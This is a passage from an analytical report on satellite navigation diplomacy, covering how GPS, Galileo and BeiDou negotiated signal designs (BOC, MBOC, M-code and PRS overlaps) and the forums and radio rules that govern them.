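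Engineers write such a signal as BOC(m,n), where the subcarrier has a frequency of m × 1.023 megahertz (MHz) and the code runs at n × 1.023 million chips per second. So m determines roughly how far each lobe is from the centre, and n determines how far the lobe extends on either side of its own middle. For M-code, which is BOC(10,5), the lobes are 10 × 1.023 = 10.23 MHz from the centre and extend 5 × 1.023 = 5.115 MHz either way, so each runs from about 5.1 to 15.3 MHz from the centre.

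The same calculation for the signals in dispute, all of which share a centre at 1575.42 MHz, gives these figures:

| Signal | Distance of each lobe from the centre (MHz) | Range of each lobe (MHz from the centre) |
|---|---|---|
| M-code, BOC(10,5) | 10.23 | 5.1 to 15.3 |
| Open signal Europe preferred, BOC(1.5,1.5) | 1.53 | 0 to 3.1 |
| Open signal in the agreement, BOC(1,1) | 1.02 | 0 to 2.0 |
| PRS in the agreement, BOC(15,2.5) | 15.35 | 12.8 to 17.9 |

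The table omits Europe's original plan for PRS because it would repeat the first row. According to Beidleman, PRS was to have the same modulation as M-code. If an American commander wanted to jam PRS receivers that an enemy unit had obtained, the jammer would have to fill the band from 5.1 to 15.3 MHz on each side of the centre with noise, and American receivers in the area would be using the same band. The commander would have to choose between leaving the enemy with a good signal and denying M-code to American troops and bombs.

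Some Americans suspected that this was the purpose. Lewis mentions the speculation without endorsing it. Beidleman goes further and argues that the overlap would have forced Washington to include Europe in decisions about jamming. He also quotes an EU demand for "a political agreement" on cooperation before any crisis. The Europeans maintained that they had chosen the signal because it was the most robust in peacetime, though they may have had both motives.

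The solution was to move PRS further from the centre frequency. With a subcarrier at 15 × 1.023 = 15.345 MHz, its lobes still overlap the outer edges of M-code's, but M-code has no power at 15.345 MHz, the middle of the PRS lobe, and PRS has none at 10.23 MHz, the middle of M-code's. An army can therefore concentrate its jamming on one signal and do much less harm to the other.

The dispute over the open signal, which anyone could use, was less clear-cut. CORDIS's *EU and US fail to agree on interoperability of satellite navigation systems* reported early in 2004 that Europe wanted BOC(1.5,1.5) because it would be the most accurate, while American officials said that jamming it would disrupt M-code. By the figures in the table, a gap of 2 MHz separates the main lobes of BOC(1.5,1.5) from those of M-code, and the gap grows to 3 MHz with BOC(1,1). But every BOC signal also has weaker side lobes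 outside its main lobes, and so does a jammer that imitates it. At M-code's frequencies, the side lobes of BOC(1.5,1.5) peak about 50% higher than those of BOC(1,1), and a jammer is vastly more powerful than a satellite signal that has travelled some 20,000 kilometres.

The American objection therefore makes technical sense, but nobody outside the negotiations can check how much it mattered, because the thresholds for acceptable harm to M-code are classified. BOC(1.5,1.5) may have failed them by a wide margin or a narrow one. Europe's reluctance also made sense. A signal with more power far from the centre varies faster, so a receiver can time it more precisely. That power made BOC(1.5,1.5) better for civilians but also brought it closer to M-code.

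### From one system to two

Lewis describes three stages in the American position. Washington first argued that a modernised GPS would make Galileo unnecessary. It then argued that if Europe insisted on building Galileo, the satellites should form a sub-constellation of GPS. From 2003 it accepted that there would be two independent systems and tried to make them compatible.

The State Department's *Media Note Explains U.S. Position on GPS-Galileo* (March 2002) said there was "no compelling need for Galileo". A European Commission spokesman replied that the need was a matter for Europe, adding "we don't like monopolies, as you know", according to Geospatial World's *EU rejects U.S. criticism of satellite project*. But the same American note offered cooperation if Europe went ahead, and three months earlier General Richard Myers, the most senior American officer, had called Galileo "a European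 decision" and said that his only issue was the frequencies. Officials in Washington evidently saw no need for Galileo but were also willing to accept it if the frequency issue could be resolved, and the second position gradually prevailed.

Europe's decision to fund Galileo seems to have settled whether it would go ahead. The American tone softened within days of the vote in March 2002, as Times Higher Education's *Green light for Galileo draws cautious American reaction* (2002) noted, and Lewis says that by 2003 the United States had recognised that it could not stop the project. The United States still kept up the pressure over Galileo's signals. In January 2003 Canada's foreign minister assured the American ambassador of support for moving Galileo off M-code's frequencies, according to a US diplomatic cable published by Scoop. By January 2004 the State Department wrote of an opportunity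 to create "independent, cooperative systems".

That phrase comes from the State Department's *U.S., EU Working on Global Positioning Systems Agreement* (2004), which also describes the first breakthrough, at talks in The Hague in November 2003, when the Commission proposed a new signal for PRS that met the American concerns. The next round, in Washington, ended without agreement on the open signal. The United States then offered to put BOC(1,1) on its next generation of satellites, GPS III, if Europe used the same signal for Galileo. According to Beidleman, it also offered a "favorable view" of exports of parts such as atomic clocks built for space. The Commission's chief negotiator responded positively in February, and the two sides initialled a text in May.

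Sources disagree about which side gave way on the open signal. Lewis describes the result as, in effect, the adoption of "the European signal structure" as an international standard. CORDIS reported during the talks that the Americans were proposing BOC(1,1) and the Europeans were resisting it as less accurate. The second account is more convincing because it fits each side's technical interests. Europe gave up some accuracy but gained the status of an equal. A member of the American team told Beidleman that the offer would mean recognising Galileo as the standard that GPS III would follow, and since Galileo was due to broadcast the signal first, European officials could present the agreement that way at home.

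### What the two sides signed

Ministers signed the agreement at Dromoland Castle in Ireland on 26 June 2004. The Official Journal of the European Union published the text in 2011 as *Agreement on the promotion, provision and use of Galileo and GPS*.

In an annex, Europe commits to BOC(15,2.5) for PRS and BOC(1,1) for all its other services in this band, and in return the United States will add BOC(1,1) to GPS in future. Either side can change its signals later, but it must first notify the other through diplomatic channels. The other side then has three months to raise concerns about national security or interference. If it does, the two must consult and check the new signal against the classified criteria. A side that changes its civilian signal can't oblige the other to follow.

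Only the United States and EU member states with a military or general information-security agreement with Washington could have the documents containing those criteria. The Commission had negotiated for Europe, but its staff initially received only "oral and visual access" to one of the three parts, with separate security rules for the others.

For civilian users, both sides promise to broadcast the offset between their clocks and to keep their coordinate frames as close as possible to the international one. They will also publish enough about their open signals for anyone to build a receiver. They promise to try to provide those signals without direct fees, but they do not guarantee it.

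On trade, each side affirms that it will not discriminate against the other's goods and services, and that it should not use technical rules as a disguised barrier. Article 5 requires a government only to consult the other before it mandates the use of its own system, and PRS is exempt even from that. AIN's *Agreement on Galileo seen as enhancing GPS*, in the aviation press, described a broader commitment, reporting that neither side would require the use of its own system in its airspace. American companies gained advance warning of a mandate and a chance to argue against it, in addition to whatever protection world trade rules already gave them.

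The agreement also set up four working groups: one on compatibility and interoperability, one on trade and civilian applications, one on the next generation of satellites, and one on security. The groups could amend the technical documents by mutual agreement without reopening the whole treaty, so engineers could keep improving the signals after it was signed.

### The better signal of 2007

Under Article 11, the parties were to optimise BOC(1,1), and engineers soon found a way to recover some of the accuracy Europe had given up. An expert group recommended a design called multiplexed BOC (MBOC) in March 2006, and the two sides adopted it on 26 July 2007.

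MBOC puts ten elevenths of the signal's power into BOC(1,1) and one eleventh into BOC(6,1). The lobes of BOC(6,1) are 6 × 1.023 = 6.138 MHz from the centre, inside the inner edge of M-code's range. A little power that far out lets a receiver time the signal more precisely. This is particularly useful near buildings, where the receiver can better separate the direct signal from slightly later echoes. ESA describes one eleventh as a compromise, enough to improve considerably on BOC(1,1) without putting too much power on top of M-code and PRS.

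The two systems combine the waveforms differently, according to the signal chart in Safran's *The GNSS Spectrum* (2024). Galileo adds the two together and broadcasts both all the time. GPS switches between them, using BOC(6,1) for 4 of every 33 chips in the pilot, the part of the signal that receivers use for tracking. The pilot has three quarters of the signal's power, so BOC(6,1) gets 3/4 × 4/33 = 1/11 of the total, the same share as in Galileo. Each operator could therefore choose its own design and still give receiver makers nearly the same signal.

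According to the official announcement, *United States and the European Union Announce Final Design* (2007), receivers using the new signal should track satellites more accurately amid echoes, noise and interference. The change didn't reopen the dispute about jamming, because both sides had by then agreed on a method for testing proposals against M-code. *Joint Statement on GPS and Galileo Cooperation* (Hodgkins and Karamitsos, 2008) reported that one Galileo test satellite had begun sending the 2004 signals in 2006, and that a second had been sending MBOC and the clock offset since April 2008.

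### What each side kept for itself

The agreement created no joint authority over the satellites. Article 14 describes the two systems as "independently funded and operated", and says only that the parties intend to discuss closer coordination once Galileo is working. The ideas it lists are a council that would meet once or twice a year, a small secretariat and some liaison officers. The parties settle disputes by consultation, with no court or arbitrator, and either can leave on a year's notice.

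Lewis regretted this. A combined GPS and Galileo network would have needed fewer satellites than two separate ones, saving both sides money, and could have given better service. But each side would then have relied on satellites the other could switch off, and Europe was building Galileo to end that dependence.

The United States and Europe also kept the means to deny service. The promise of compatibility "shall not apply locally to areas of military operations", so the United States may jam Galileo on a battlefield, and Europe may do the same to GPS. The obligation to keep the open signals available has an exception for national security. Europe had never planned to give up this power. In 2002 European Sources Online described a proposed security board of member states that would decide whether to withdraw Galileo's signals. Galileo therefore gave users in third countries a second provider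 that could also cut off service. Having two such providers is still better for these users than having one, provided the two don't act together.

Galileo has become less strictly civilian over the years. In 2026 a Commission official said that Europe was adapting its satellite navigation services "toward the security and defense user", according to Inside GNSS's *From GNSS to PNT Systems* (2026). The Americans who doubted in 2001 that Galileo would stay civilian were right about this shift, if not about the danger to the United States.

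### How far the deal was a precedent

Lewis, writing in June 2004 just before the signing, was cautious. He saw the talks as a negotiation among equals, unlike the Joint Strike Fighter, an aircraft programme in which, he said, Americans owned the plan and Europeans could pay to take part. The 1998 statement with Japan had been only a partial model, because it involved no conflict over spectrum. Galileo showed that Washington could come to terms with an ally's rival system, but Lewis could not tell whether this was the start of a new kind of partnership or the "last gesture" of a declining one. He also warned that the agreement would fail if the security working group could not find a way to keep Galileo's services from hostile users.

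The agreement has lasted better than Lewis feared, although it did not formally enter into force until December 2011 and expired in December 2021 before the EU had approved an extension. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2022/1089* (2022) approved the extension the following June, unamended and backdated. The current five-year term ends on 11 December 2026 and renews automatically unless one side gives notice at least three months earlier. The arrangement that has lasted is roughly what Lewis called a "neutral, noninterference approach", without the active collaboration he hoped for, in which the two systems would be planned as one.

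The NATO alliance was one of several circumstances that made the deal easier to reach. NATO forces relied on GPS too, so an overlap with M-code threatened European pilots as well as American ones, and a senior NATO official publicly warned of the risk to friendly troops. Some of the EU's own defence ministries therefore partly sided with the United States. Existing security agreements also let the Americans show classified criteria to several European governments, which could then judge the objection for themselves.

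Timing helped just as much. Galileo had no satellites in orbit, so moving its signals reduced its planned performance somewhat but required very little change to hardware. GPS III was also still a plan, so the United States could easily promise to add a new civilian signal to it. Under ITU rules, Europe had to have a satellite transmitting by 13 February 2006 or lose its claim to the frequencies, and it could not finish the design until it knew which signals the satellite would send.

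Finally, each side could give the other something it wanted without sacrificing its own main aim. The United States wanted M-code protected and its companies treated fairly. Europe wanted Galileo recognised as an equal, a common signal that would help sell its receivers, and easier access to American components. Neither had to give up its own satellites or trust the other to keep its signal on during a war. Compliance was also unusually easy to check, since anyone with a suitable antenna can see what a satellite is broadcasting.

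The alliance is the hardest of these conditions to reproduce. A state without a security agreement with the United States could have negotiated over the same frequencies and bargained with its own satellites, but it could not have seen the criteria its signals were supposed to meet.

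## BeiDou's frequency dispute with Europe and its agreement with the United States

China is not an ally of the United States or the EU, but it negotiated with both over satellite signals. Its dispute with Europe concerned an overlap between two encrypted government signals, much like the overlap with M-code that Europe and the United States had settled in 2004. China and the EU began talks around 2007 and were still negotiating in late 2012, and it is unclear whether they ever reached a settlement. China's talks with the United States concerned open civilian signals, and in December 2017 the two governments announced that receivers could use BeiDou and GPS together.

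### How China joined Galileo and lost its place

In 2003 China promised 200 million euros to take part in developing Galileo. The Christian Science Monitor's *China asserts itself in GPS turf war* called this a coup for Jacques Chirac, who wanted a "multipolar" world with less American influence. Dinerman, in the July 2006 commentary *Galileo gets a Chinese overlay*, thought China had more practical aims, which were to launch Galileo satellites on its own rockets and to learn how to build a modern navigation system.

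The agreement did not give China access to Galileo's secure parts. The Swedish text on the legal site lagen.nu (2005) covers research, manufacturing, market development and radio spectrum, among other fields, but requires a separate agreement for cooperation on PRS, Galileo's encrypted government signal, and for any exchange of classified information. Officials from both sides expressed satisfaction after a meeting in Beijing in June 2005, according to Times Higher Education's *China and Europe* (2005). But Europe then refused China a seat on the Supervisory Authority, the body that owned and oversaw Galileo. By 2007 China had no part in the major decisions. Inside GNSS's *Brussels View* attributes this to European security concerns and the collapse of the plan to finance Galileo partly with private money.

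Gongling Sun, the European representative of a state-owned Chinese space company, said, "We were invited, and then we were uninvited." Shen Dingli, a security expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, told The Christian Science Monitor that China had no great need for Galileo. He also said that a major power had to secure its own economic and military independence, an argument much like the one Europe had made about GPS.

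China had begun BeiDou in 1994, well before the rejection, and the system was providing a basic service at home by the end of 2000. Eric Hagt, a space analyst in Washington, thought the rejection made China build the larger system faster, which is plausible. *China's BeiDou Navigation Satellite System in the New Era* (2022), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, instead describes three planned steps, from a Chinese to a regional to a global service, with core technologies kept "firmly in our own hands". However, the Chinese government would be unlikely to credit a European rejection in a white paper.

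### Two encrypted signals in the same spectrum

China planned its own encrypted signal, the Authorized Service, on frequencies that overlapped those of PRS. The overlap did no harm in normal use, because a receiver picks out a signal by its code, so two signals can share a frequency as long as the total noise stays low. But as with M-code, neither side could jam the other's encrypted signal without losing its own.

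The Christian Science Monitor described the problem a little differently, as Europe being unable to jam BeiDou's open signal. SpaceNews, a trade publication that followed the dispute for years, reported that the dispute was about the two encrypted services. European officials wanted to separate PRS from every other signal, open or encrypted. In *Galileo's View on Compatibility*, European GNSS Programmes' slides for a 2010 UN committee meeting in Turin, they complained of "unacceptable frequency overlap" in two bands, including the one GPS and Galileo share for open signals.

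The overlap restricted both sides equally in principle, but one side may have minded it more than the other. An army that expects to jam its enemy's signal wants the two signals apart, but one that mainly fears being jammed gets some protection from an overlap, because the enemy can't jam its signal without also jamming its own. Some observers suspected in 2009 that China wanted this protection. Hagt wondered whether the overlap was "payback" for Galileo, and Brian Weeden, a former US Air Force officer, later suggested the same at a round table in Brussels.

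The shortage of spectrum for satellite navigation could also explain the overlap. SpaceNews noted that an encrypted signal from any of the four global systems would be hard to place without overlapping another system's, and Europe itself had originally put PRS on top of M-code. None of the people who suspected revenge cited a Chinese document, so the motive remains a guess.

### Why the ITU could not decide

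The ITU, which regulates radio frequencies, seems the obvious body to settle the dispute. Its rules generally give priority to the earlier system when one would interfere with another. Europe launched its first test satellite in December 2005, and China put its first satellite into a comparable orbit in April 2007. Both met their ITU deadlines and were using frequencies that the ITU had opened to navigation.

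But priority protects a system only against interference. In 2009 a Commission spokesman warned of a risk that the two systems would make each other unusable, but by October 2012 neither side had alleged interference, according to SpaceNews. Europe stood to lose the ability to jam selectively, which ITU rules don't protect. An ITU official told SpaceNews that the organisation could offer the two sides a place to talk but that its mandate did not cover this kind of dispute.

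Europe also raised the matter in the UN's committee of satellite navigation providers, which had no power to enforce anything. The European slides from Turin describe a further problem, in which system A has agreements with B and with C, but B and C then can't agree with each other unless one of them changes a signal it has already settled with A. This raises the question of whether to reopen the older agreements. The slides don't name the systems, but Galileo was in roughly B's position, because the 2004 agreement with the United States had fixed where PRS would go. Michael Shaw, the director of the US coordination office for satellite navigation, said in 2009 that moving it again would almost certainly mean renegotiating that agreement.

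### The talks from 2009 to 2012

European negotiators had trouble from the beginning. They complained that they could not get BeiDou's basic technical details. According to an early SpaceNews editorial, they also weren't sure they were talking to the right people, because they met officials from China's science ministry but the military had considerable influence over the programme.

At a conference in Munich on 5 March 2009, Yin Jun of the science ministry admitted that "we have made no concrete progress" after two years of talks. He said this was partly because Chinese engineers had been too busy building BeiDou to spend much time on the frequency problem. Paul Verhoef, who headed the Commission's Galileo unit, replied that Europe had proposed technical solutions and was waiting for an answer.

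Waiting suited China better than Europe because China planned ten launches in the following 20 months, whereas Europe had not yet chosen a contractor for its main batch of 26 satellites. Europe was already preparing for the possibility that it, rather than China, would have to change its signals. ESA's Galileo manager, Javier Benedicto, said that Europe would order the satellites in three groups about two years apart, which would leave time to alter PRS if BeiDou's presence in orbit made that necessary.

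Europe also had little to bargain with. During the dispute over M-code, the United States had threatened to end all cooperation on satellite navigation and had also offered help with technology. Dinerman pointed out that Europe had no alliance with China and limited commercial influence over it, and thought Europe's only real leverage might be a threat to sell arms to Taiwan. Shen said that Europe would have to offer China good enough compensation to move, and that if the frequency had unique military advantages, "we are not going to trade".

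In January 2011 the European Commission called the overlap "a major problem for the security of the EU" and said that only support from Europe's top political authorities could solve it, SpaceNews reported. At a summit in Brussels on 20 September 2012, the EU and China agreed to discuss the frequencies that December within the ITU's framework. Paul Weissenberg, the Commission official who had prepared the agreement, thought the attempt worthwhile but didn't explain what he hoped the ITU would do.

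By then BeiDou had 11 satellites in orbit and Galileo had two. One industry official suggested to SpaceNews that Europe could raise the power of PRS to drown out the Chinese signal, but added that China would respond by raising its own. If each side doubled its power, neither would gain an advantage, and everyone else would face more noise.

It is unclear whether the December meeting took place or what came of it. Karl Bergquist, who handled ESA's relations with China, told the round table in Brussels, apparently also in 2012, that "now, no one talks about it any more". The chapter on international cooperation in China's 2022 white paper describes frequency coordination under ITU rules in general terms and mentions no settlement with Europe. ITU's *Resolution 610 (Rev. WRC-19)* (2019) records that bilateral talks had so far resolved technical compatibility between navigation systems, but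 that refers to interference, which was never the real difficulty here.

The two sides may have settled the dispute privately, since governments rarely publish details of military signals, or they may have accepted the overlap. Either way, both finished building their systems and put them into service.

### GPS and BeiDou: from operators to diplomats

China's talks with the United States went better. The Space Review reported that at the UN committee's meeting in Pasadena in December 2008, the Americans reached agreement with China on a few minor issues, while the Europeans made no progress on the overlap. The operators of GPS and BeiDou had been holding their own talks under the ITU since 2007, and in 2010 they concluded that the two systems were radio-frequency compatible.

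This kind of coordination requires engineers to calculate how much noise one system adds for receivers using the other. They add up the power that the first system's satellites contribute at a receiver and account for how far the two systems' signals overlap in frequency. Inside GNSS's *Inside Galileo*, a memoir by the Galileo signal designer Guenter Hein, gives the limit that Europe and the United States had used in their shared band. Neither system could reduce the other's signal-to-noise ratio by more than 0.1 decibels, or about 2%. Hein writes that their method became the international standard, but the US–China documents give no figure for GPS and BeiDou.

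In 2012 the United States said on its official GPS diplomacy page, *International Cooperation*, that it was interested in more talks with China about civilian services. Delegations from the two countries met in Beijing on 19 May 2014 and set up a regular dialogue. The China Satellite Navigation Office and U.S. Department of State's *Joint Statement U.S.–China Civil Global Navigation Satellite Systems (GNSS) Cooperation* (2014) lists civilian signals, aviation, performance monitoring and interference detection among the topics. Both sides also agreed to form a working group.

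The dialogue's main product was a second statement, the China Satellite Navigation Office and U.S. Department of State's *Joint Statement on Civil Signal Compatibility and Interoperability*. GPS World's *US, China cooperate on interoperability for better civilian service* dates it to 4 December 2017. In a few paragraphs, the two offices repeated their 2010 conclusion that GPS and BeiDou are compatible "under the framework" of the ITU. They also found that L1C, a newer civilian GPS signal, and B1C, its BeiDou counterpart, were interoperable, so that people could get better service by using both "without a significant increase in receiver cost or complexity".

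### How different waveforms can work together

L1C and B1C are different signals, though both follow MBOC, the design that Europe and the United States adopted in 2007. MBOC specifies only how a signal spreads its power across frequencies, with ten parts of BOC(1,1) to one part of BOC(6,1), so any waveform with this mixture qualifies.

GPS alternates between the two, whereas BeiDou sends both at the same time on two copies of the carrier wave, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. The product of the two copies averages to zero over a full cycle, so a receiver can separate the two signals, and their powers add up to give the required mixture.

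For a receiver maker, the shared spectrum matters most. L1C and B1C have the same centre frequency, 1575.42 MHz, so one antenna and one set of radio components can handle both. The difference in waveforms affects only the digital stage, where the receiver compares the incoming signal with a copy it generates. This copy is slightly different for each system. A cheap receiver can ignore the BOC(6,1) part of both signals and use the rest, with some loss of accuracy.

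China had a commercial reason for choosing its own waveform. Two British engineers who had worked on the European signal filed patents covering MBOC, and a company began asking manufacturers for royalties. Researchers at Tsinghua University published the alternative in 2010. Inside GNSS reports that Chinese technical documents describe it as performing equally well "while avoiding MBOC patent risk". China could therefore join a standard it had not helped negotiate, without needing anyone's permission to use it.

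### What the 2017 statement left out

The statement covers only civilian signals and does not mention M-code or China's Authorized Service. The wording of its first finding helped the two sides avoid both. Compatibility "under the framework" of the ITU means only that the systems don't interfere with each other in normal use, and leaves out the national-security test in American policy. Galileo and BeiDou also met that standard throughout their dispute.

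China also gained no access to American technology. US export rules barred it from almost all technology connected with satellite navigation, and a 2012 report to Congress from the Defense and State departments recommended keeping the controls on navigation satellites while relaxing others. By contrast, the United States had offered Europe easier access to components as part of their 2004 deal.

Neither side accepted any limit on what it could put into orbit. China had launched the first two satellites of its global constellation the month before the agreement, and it later completed the set of 30. A more capable generation with greater resistance to interference is on the way, according to China Daily's *Beidou to go global with new satellites* (2026).

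The statement was legally far weaker than the US–European agreement. The heads of two government offices signed it, and they agreed only to continue their consultations, with no duty to give notice before changing a signal. RNT Foundation's *China, US Cooperate on SatNav* (2017) pointed out that Americans who used BeiDou were still technically breaking the law, because foreign signals needed official approval. The EU had applied for approval in 2012 and was still waiting. Phone makers had nevertheless built receivers for all the foreign systems into their products.

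### The dialogue after 2017

The consultations soon stopped. Auerbach (2022) noted in a State Department briefing, *U.S. GPS/GNSS International Activities Update*, that the US–China working groups "have not met since 2018", and he repeated this in March 2023. He gave no reason. Relations between the two governments had worsened, which may be why, but the engineers may also have finished most of what they were allowed to discuss.

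The most recent briefing, the U.S. Department of State's *U.S. GPS/GNSS International Activities Update* (April 2026), lists meetings with Europe in February and Japan in March, and others planned with Europe in June and South Korea in September. For China, it mentions only the 2017 statement and discussions about compatibility through the ITU "as needed". The two governments still meet in the UN committee, and China chaired its forum for satellite operators in October 2025.

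American policy had also changed. In 2010 it encouraged interoperability with foreign systems in general, but it later restricted this to "likeminded nations", a phrase that is hard to apply to China.

The two systems have remained interoperable despite all this. Their satellites still broadcast the signals, and because China publishes BeiDou's open specifications, a manufacturer can build a receiver for both systems without any diplomatic agreement. China also has an incentive to keep B1C easy to use, since few foreign buyers would want a receiver that worked only with BeiDou. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that a Chinese official told a trade summit in September 2026 that companies were exporting BeiDou products to more than 140 countries and regions.

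### Was the subject technical, or was the deal just cheap?

China's dispute with Europe, like its talks with the United States, was about signal design in the same part of the radio spectrum, but technical proposals did not resolve it. This counts against at least the simple form of the explanation that the American talks succeeded because they were technical and civilian, which let specialists settle the questions without getting into the wider rivalry.

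The Russian case is also evidence against this view. The United States had been working with Russia since 2004, mainly to make GPS and GLONASS interoperable for civilians. According to *U.S. Cooperation Efforts*, all of this work has been on hold since April 2014, the month after Russia annexed Crimea. The United States opened its dialogue with China a month later. Both sets of talks were equally technical, so their subject can't explain why one stopped as the other began.

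Both sides gave up almost nothing in the 2017 agreement. The United States publicly treated a competitor to GPS as an equal. China had to design B1C around a foreign standard and find a way past the patents, but the design was seven years old by then, and the first satellites of the global system were already in orbit. The two governments were largely confirming that signals each had chosen for its own reasons worked well together.

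The size of the concessions required explains more of the record. To end the overlap, either Europe would have had to move PRS and reopen its agreement with Washington, or China would have had to move a signal that may have suited it where it was. Small concessions weren't sufficient for agreement between rivals, as the Russian case shows, but they seem to have been necessary. The civilian subject still mattered indirectly, because open and encrypted signals are broadcast separately, so governments could agree on the open ones without addressing the encrypted ones.

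The 2017 statement is therefore weak evidence that the same two governments could agree on limits in their 2026 talks on AI. Of the three negotiations over BeiDou, Galileo and GPS, only the one between Europe and the United States is known to have led a government to move a planned encrypted signal at another's request, and most of the governments involved in it were NATO allies.

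## Shared receivers, common forums and the jamming that continues

Companies that make navigation chips began supporting multiple satellite systems before governments had finished negotiating. In 2016 nearly 65% of the chipsets and modules on the market could use more than one system, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *GNSS User Technology*. The United States and China declared GPS and BeiDou interoperable only in 2017, and US talks with Russia about GLONASS had been on hold since 2014. The manufacturers needed only the technical description of each open signal, which the system's operator had published.

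Governments have also set up committees and radio rules that help the satellite systems work together, but these have done little to stop states from jamming the signals.

### How one chip came to use every system

A signal specification gives the radio frequency, the code that each satellite sends, and the layout of the data about its orbit and clock. With this information, a receiver chip can pick the signal out of the noise. The receiver sends nothing back, so the operator of an open signal doesn't know who is using it and can't charge individual users or turn them away.

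In 2007 the operators agreed on a shared principle of publishing the details in time for manufacturers to design receivers "on a non-discriminatory basis", according to Inside GNSS's *ICG sets up new Providers Forum to pursue compatibility among GNSS systems*. Without such a rule, an operator could give its own country's companies a head start. As Gadimova (2026) explains in *International Committee on GNSS (ICG)*, operators should also publish their policies on providing open services and the minimum performance users can expect.

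Similar signals made the chips simpler. EUSPA, the EU agency that operates Galileo, credits international coordination for compatible frequencies and a common way of telling satellites apart. Most systems put their satellites on the same frequency and give each one a different code. GLONASS originally gave its satellites different frequencies, which complicated receivers that handled both designs. But EUSPA has an interest in making coordination look successful, and the 2016 figure suggests that manufacturers would have combined the systems anyway, perhaps at a higher cost.

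By 2018 only about 30% of receivers used GPS alone, according to GSA (2018). Among the rest, the most common design supported every available constellation. In 2020 GSA described multi-system receivers as the norm. The world had 5.8 billion satellite navigation devices in 2024, and EUSPA, GSA's successor, expects almost 10 billion by 2034. It estimates that Galileo has more than 4 billion users.

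### What the extra satellites add

Receivers can now use most of the 110 navigation satellites in medium Earth orbit, according to EUSPA's *GNSS and secure SATCOM*. A user in the open can see roughly 30% of the 110 at once. At the height of GPS, satellites more than 10 degrees above the horizon are within about 66 degrees of the point overhead, measured from the centre of the Earth, and that region makes up (1 − cos 66°)/2 of the sphere on which the satellites move. The U.S. Department of State lists GPS as 24 satellites plus 3, so a user can expect to see about 8 of them. The other systems orbit at similar heights, so about 33 of the 110 satellites should be in view.

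Accuracy improves more slowly than the number of measurements grows. If measurement errors were random and independent, the position error would shrink with the square root of the number of satellites, so going from 8 to 33 would cut it roughly in half. The real gain is usually smaller, because some errors, such as atmospheric delays, affect many of the signals in a similar way.

Users gain more where buildings block the view. Suppose the buildings on a street block three quarters of the satellites that would otherwise be visible, leaving eight across all four systems, two of them from GPS. A receiver can't calculate its position from the two GPS satellites alone. All eight together give it eight equations for seven unknowns: its three coordinates, its own clock error and the offsets between GPS time and the three other system times. It can therefore calculate its position even if it has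 to work out every offset itself.

Shared receivers also partly protect a state whose own system is failing. When India's NavIC had only three working satellites, too few to give a position, a receiver that also used GPS could still have benefited from them.

### A committee that binds nobody

The operators' main forum is the International Committee on Global Navigation Satellite Systems (ICG), which governments set up through the United Nations in 2005. Gadimova, who heads its secretariat, counts 15 members and 22 international organisations. The members include all the operators, as well as countries such as Australia, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates that promote satellite navigation but have no constellation of their own.

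The operators have their own group within the committee, the Providers' Forum, whose members are China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia and the United States. This group produced the 2008 definitions of compatibility and interoperability. According to ICG's *Providers' Forum*, the operators also agreed that many uses need common frequencies, although different frequencies may work better in some cases.

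Neither body can give operators orders. Under ICG's *Terms of Reference of the International Committee on Global Navigation Satellite Systems* (2023), members decide by consensus, their recommendations "do not create legal obligations", and each participant acts on them at its own discretion. ICG's *Terms of Reference of the Providers' Forum* (2023) adds that the Forum "is not a policymaking body". Even the principle that operators should publish their signals is therefore voluntary. Most operators have good reason to follow it, since they can't attract users if nobody can receive their signals.

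Consensus also gives every member a veto, even over who may join. In October 2025 the Forum discussed an application from Pakistan, which is working on a satellite service that improves navigation signals. ICG's *Summary of the Thirty-Second Meeting of the Providers' Forum* (2025) records that India objected to how Pakistan had depicted Indian territory at earlier meetings, and said Pakistan had not answered its technical questions. China, which wanted a faster decision, thought Pakistan had answered them. Both countries complained about politicisation, and the members reached no agreement.

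The same weakness gives governments less reason to leave the committee when relations deteriorate, because attending commits them to very little. Russia and the United States jointly chair the working group on signals, even though their direct cooperation on satellite navigation stopped in 2014. China and the United States, whose bilateral working groups last met in 2018, lead a task force with the Europeans on navigation from low Earth orbit, where companies are planning new constellations. The committee has also had a group on navigation around the Moon since October 2024. In both areas, engineers can discuss frequencies while many of the systems are still being designed, which is also when Galileo's signals were easiest to change.

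The members also monitor each other's satellites. At the 2025 meeting, China presented a year of measurements from its monitoring network, covering the accuracy, continuity and availability of all four global systems. China said the network's orbit and clock data agreed closely with similar international products. Such monitoring would make it hard for an operator to hide a decline in its open service, though the committee couldn't force the operator to improve it.

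### Rules with legal force

Radio frequencies come under much firmer rules. The ITU's Radio Regulations are a treaty that binds all its member states (Ng, 2018, *ITU's Role in GNSS*). They date from 1906, and only a world conference, which decides mostly by consensus, can revise them. A government that plans a new navigation system must file its frequencies with the ITU, identify the states whose services it might affect, and negotiate with them. The ITU then records the system in a master register.

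In one band the operators share a fixed limit. Aircraft use the frequencies between 1164 and 1215 MHz for older radio navigation equipment on the ground and on board, and GPS, Galileo and BeiDou also send signals there. Ng (2016), in *RNSS & ITU Radio Regulations*, gives the ceiling for all navigation satellites combined as −121.5 decibels relative to one watt per square metre in each megahertz. There is also a recommended maximum for each satellite, 7.5 decibels lower. Since 7.5 decibels is a factor of 10^0.75, or about 5.6, six satellites at their individual maximum would exceed the ceiling if the aircraft's antenna picked them all up at full strength. (In practice the calculation gives less weight to signals that the antenna receives poorly, which leaves room for many more.)

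The operators meet regularly to add up their emissions, and the ITU observes the meetings and publishes the results. They count only real systems that have passed certain milestones, so a state can't claim part of the allowance just by filing plans. In 2016 the total was 0.48 decibels below the ceiling, so the satellites were using about 90% of the permitted power. By 2018 the margin was 0.39 decibels, and they were using about 91%. A newcomer with strong signals might therefore need the existing operators to make room for it.

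This limit binds rivals as well as allies, but it is easier to keep than most such limits because each satellite's power can be measured from the ground, all the operators have aircraft to protect, and the ceiling still left room for the systems they wanted to build.

A state that suffers interference can approach the other government directly or ask the ITU for help. A board at the ITU can then make recommendations, and the treaty also provides for diplomacy and arbitration. But the ITU cannot force a government to switch off a transmitter.

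The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), another UN agency, sets standards for what a satellite signal must deliver before airliners can rely on it. These standards now cover all four global systems. They are nearly binding, since a state must either follow them or notify ICAO that its practice differs. *U.S. Cooperation Efforts* reports that the United States also made formal commitments to ICAO about GPS service in 1994 and 2007. An airline can rely more on such a commitment than on a policy that the next president might rewrite, but it is still a promise from the government that controls the signal.

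### Licences and ground stations

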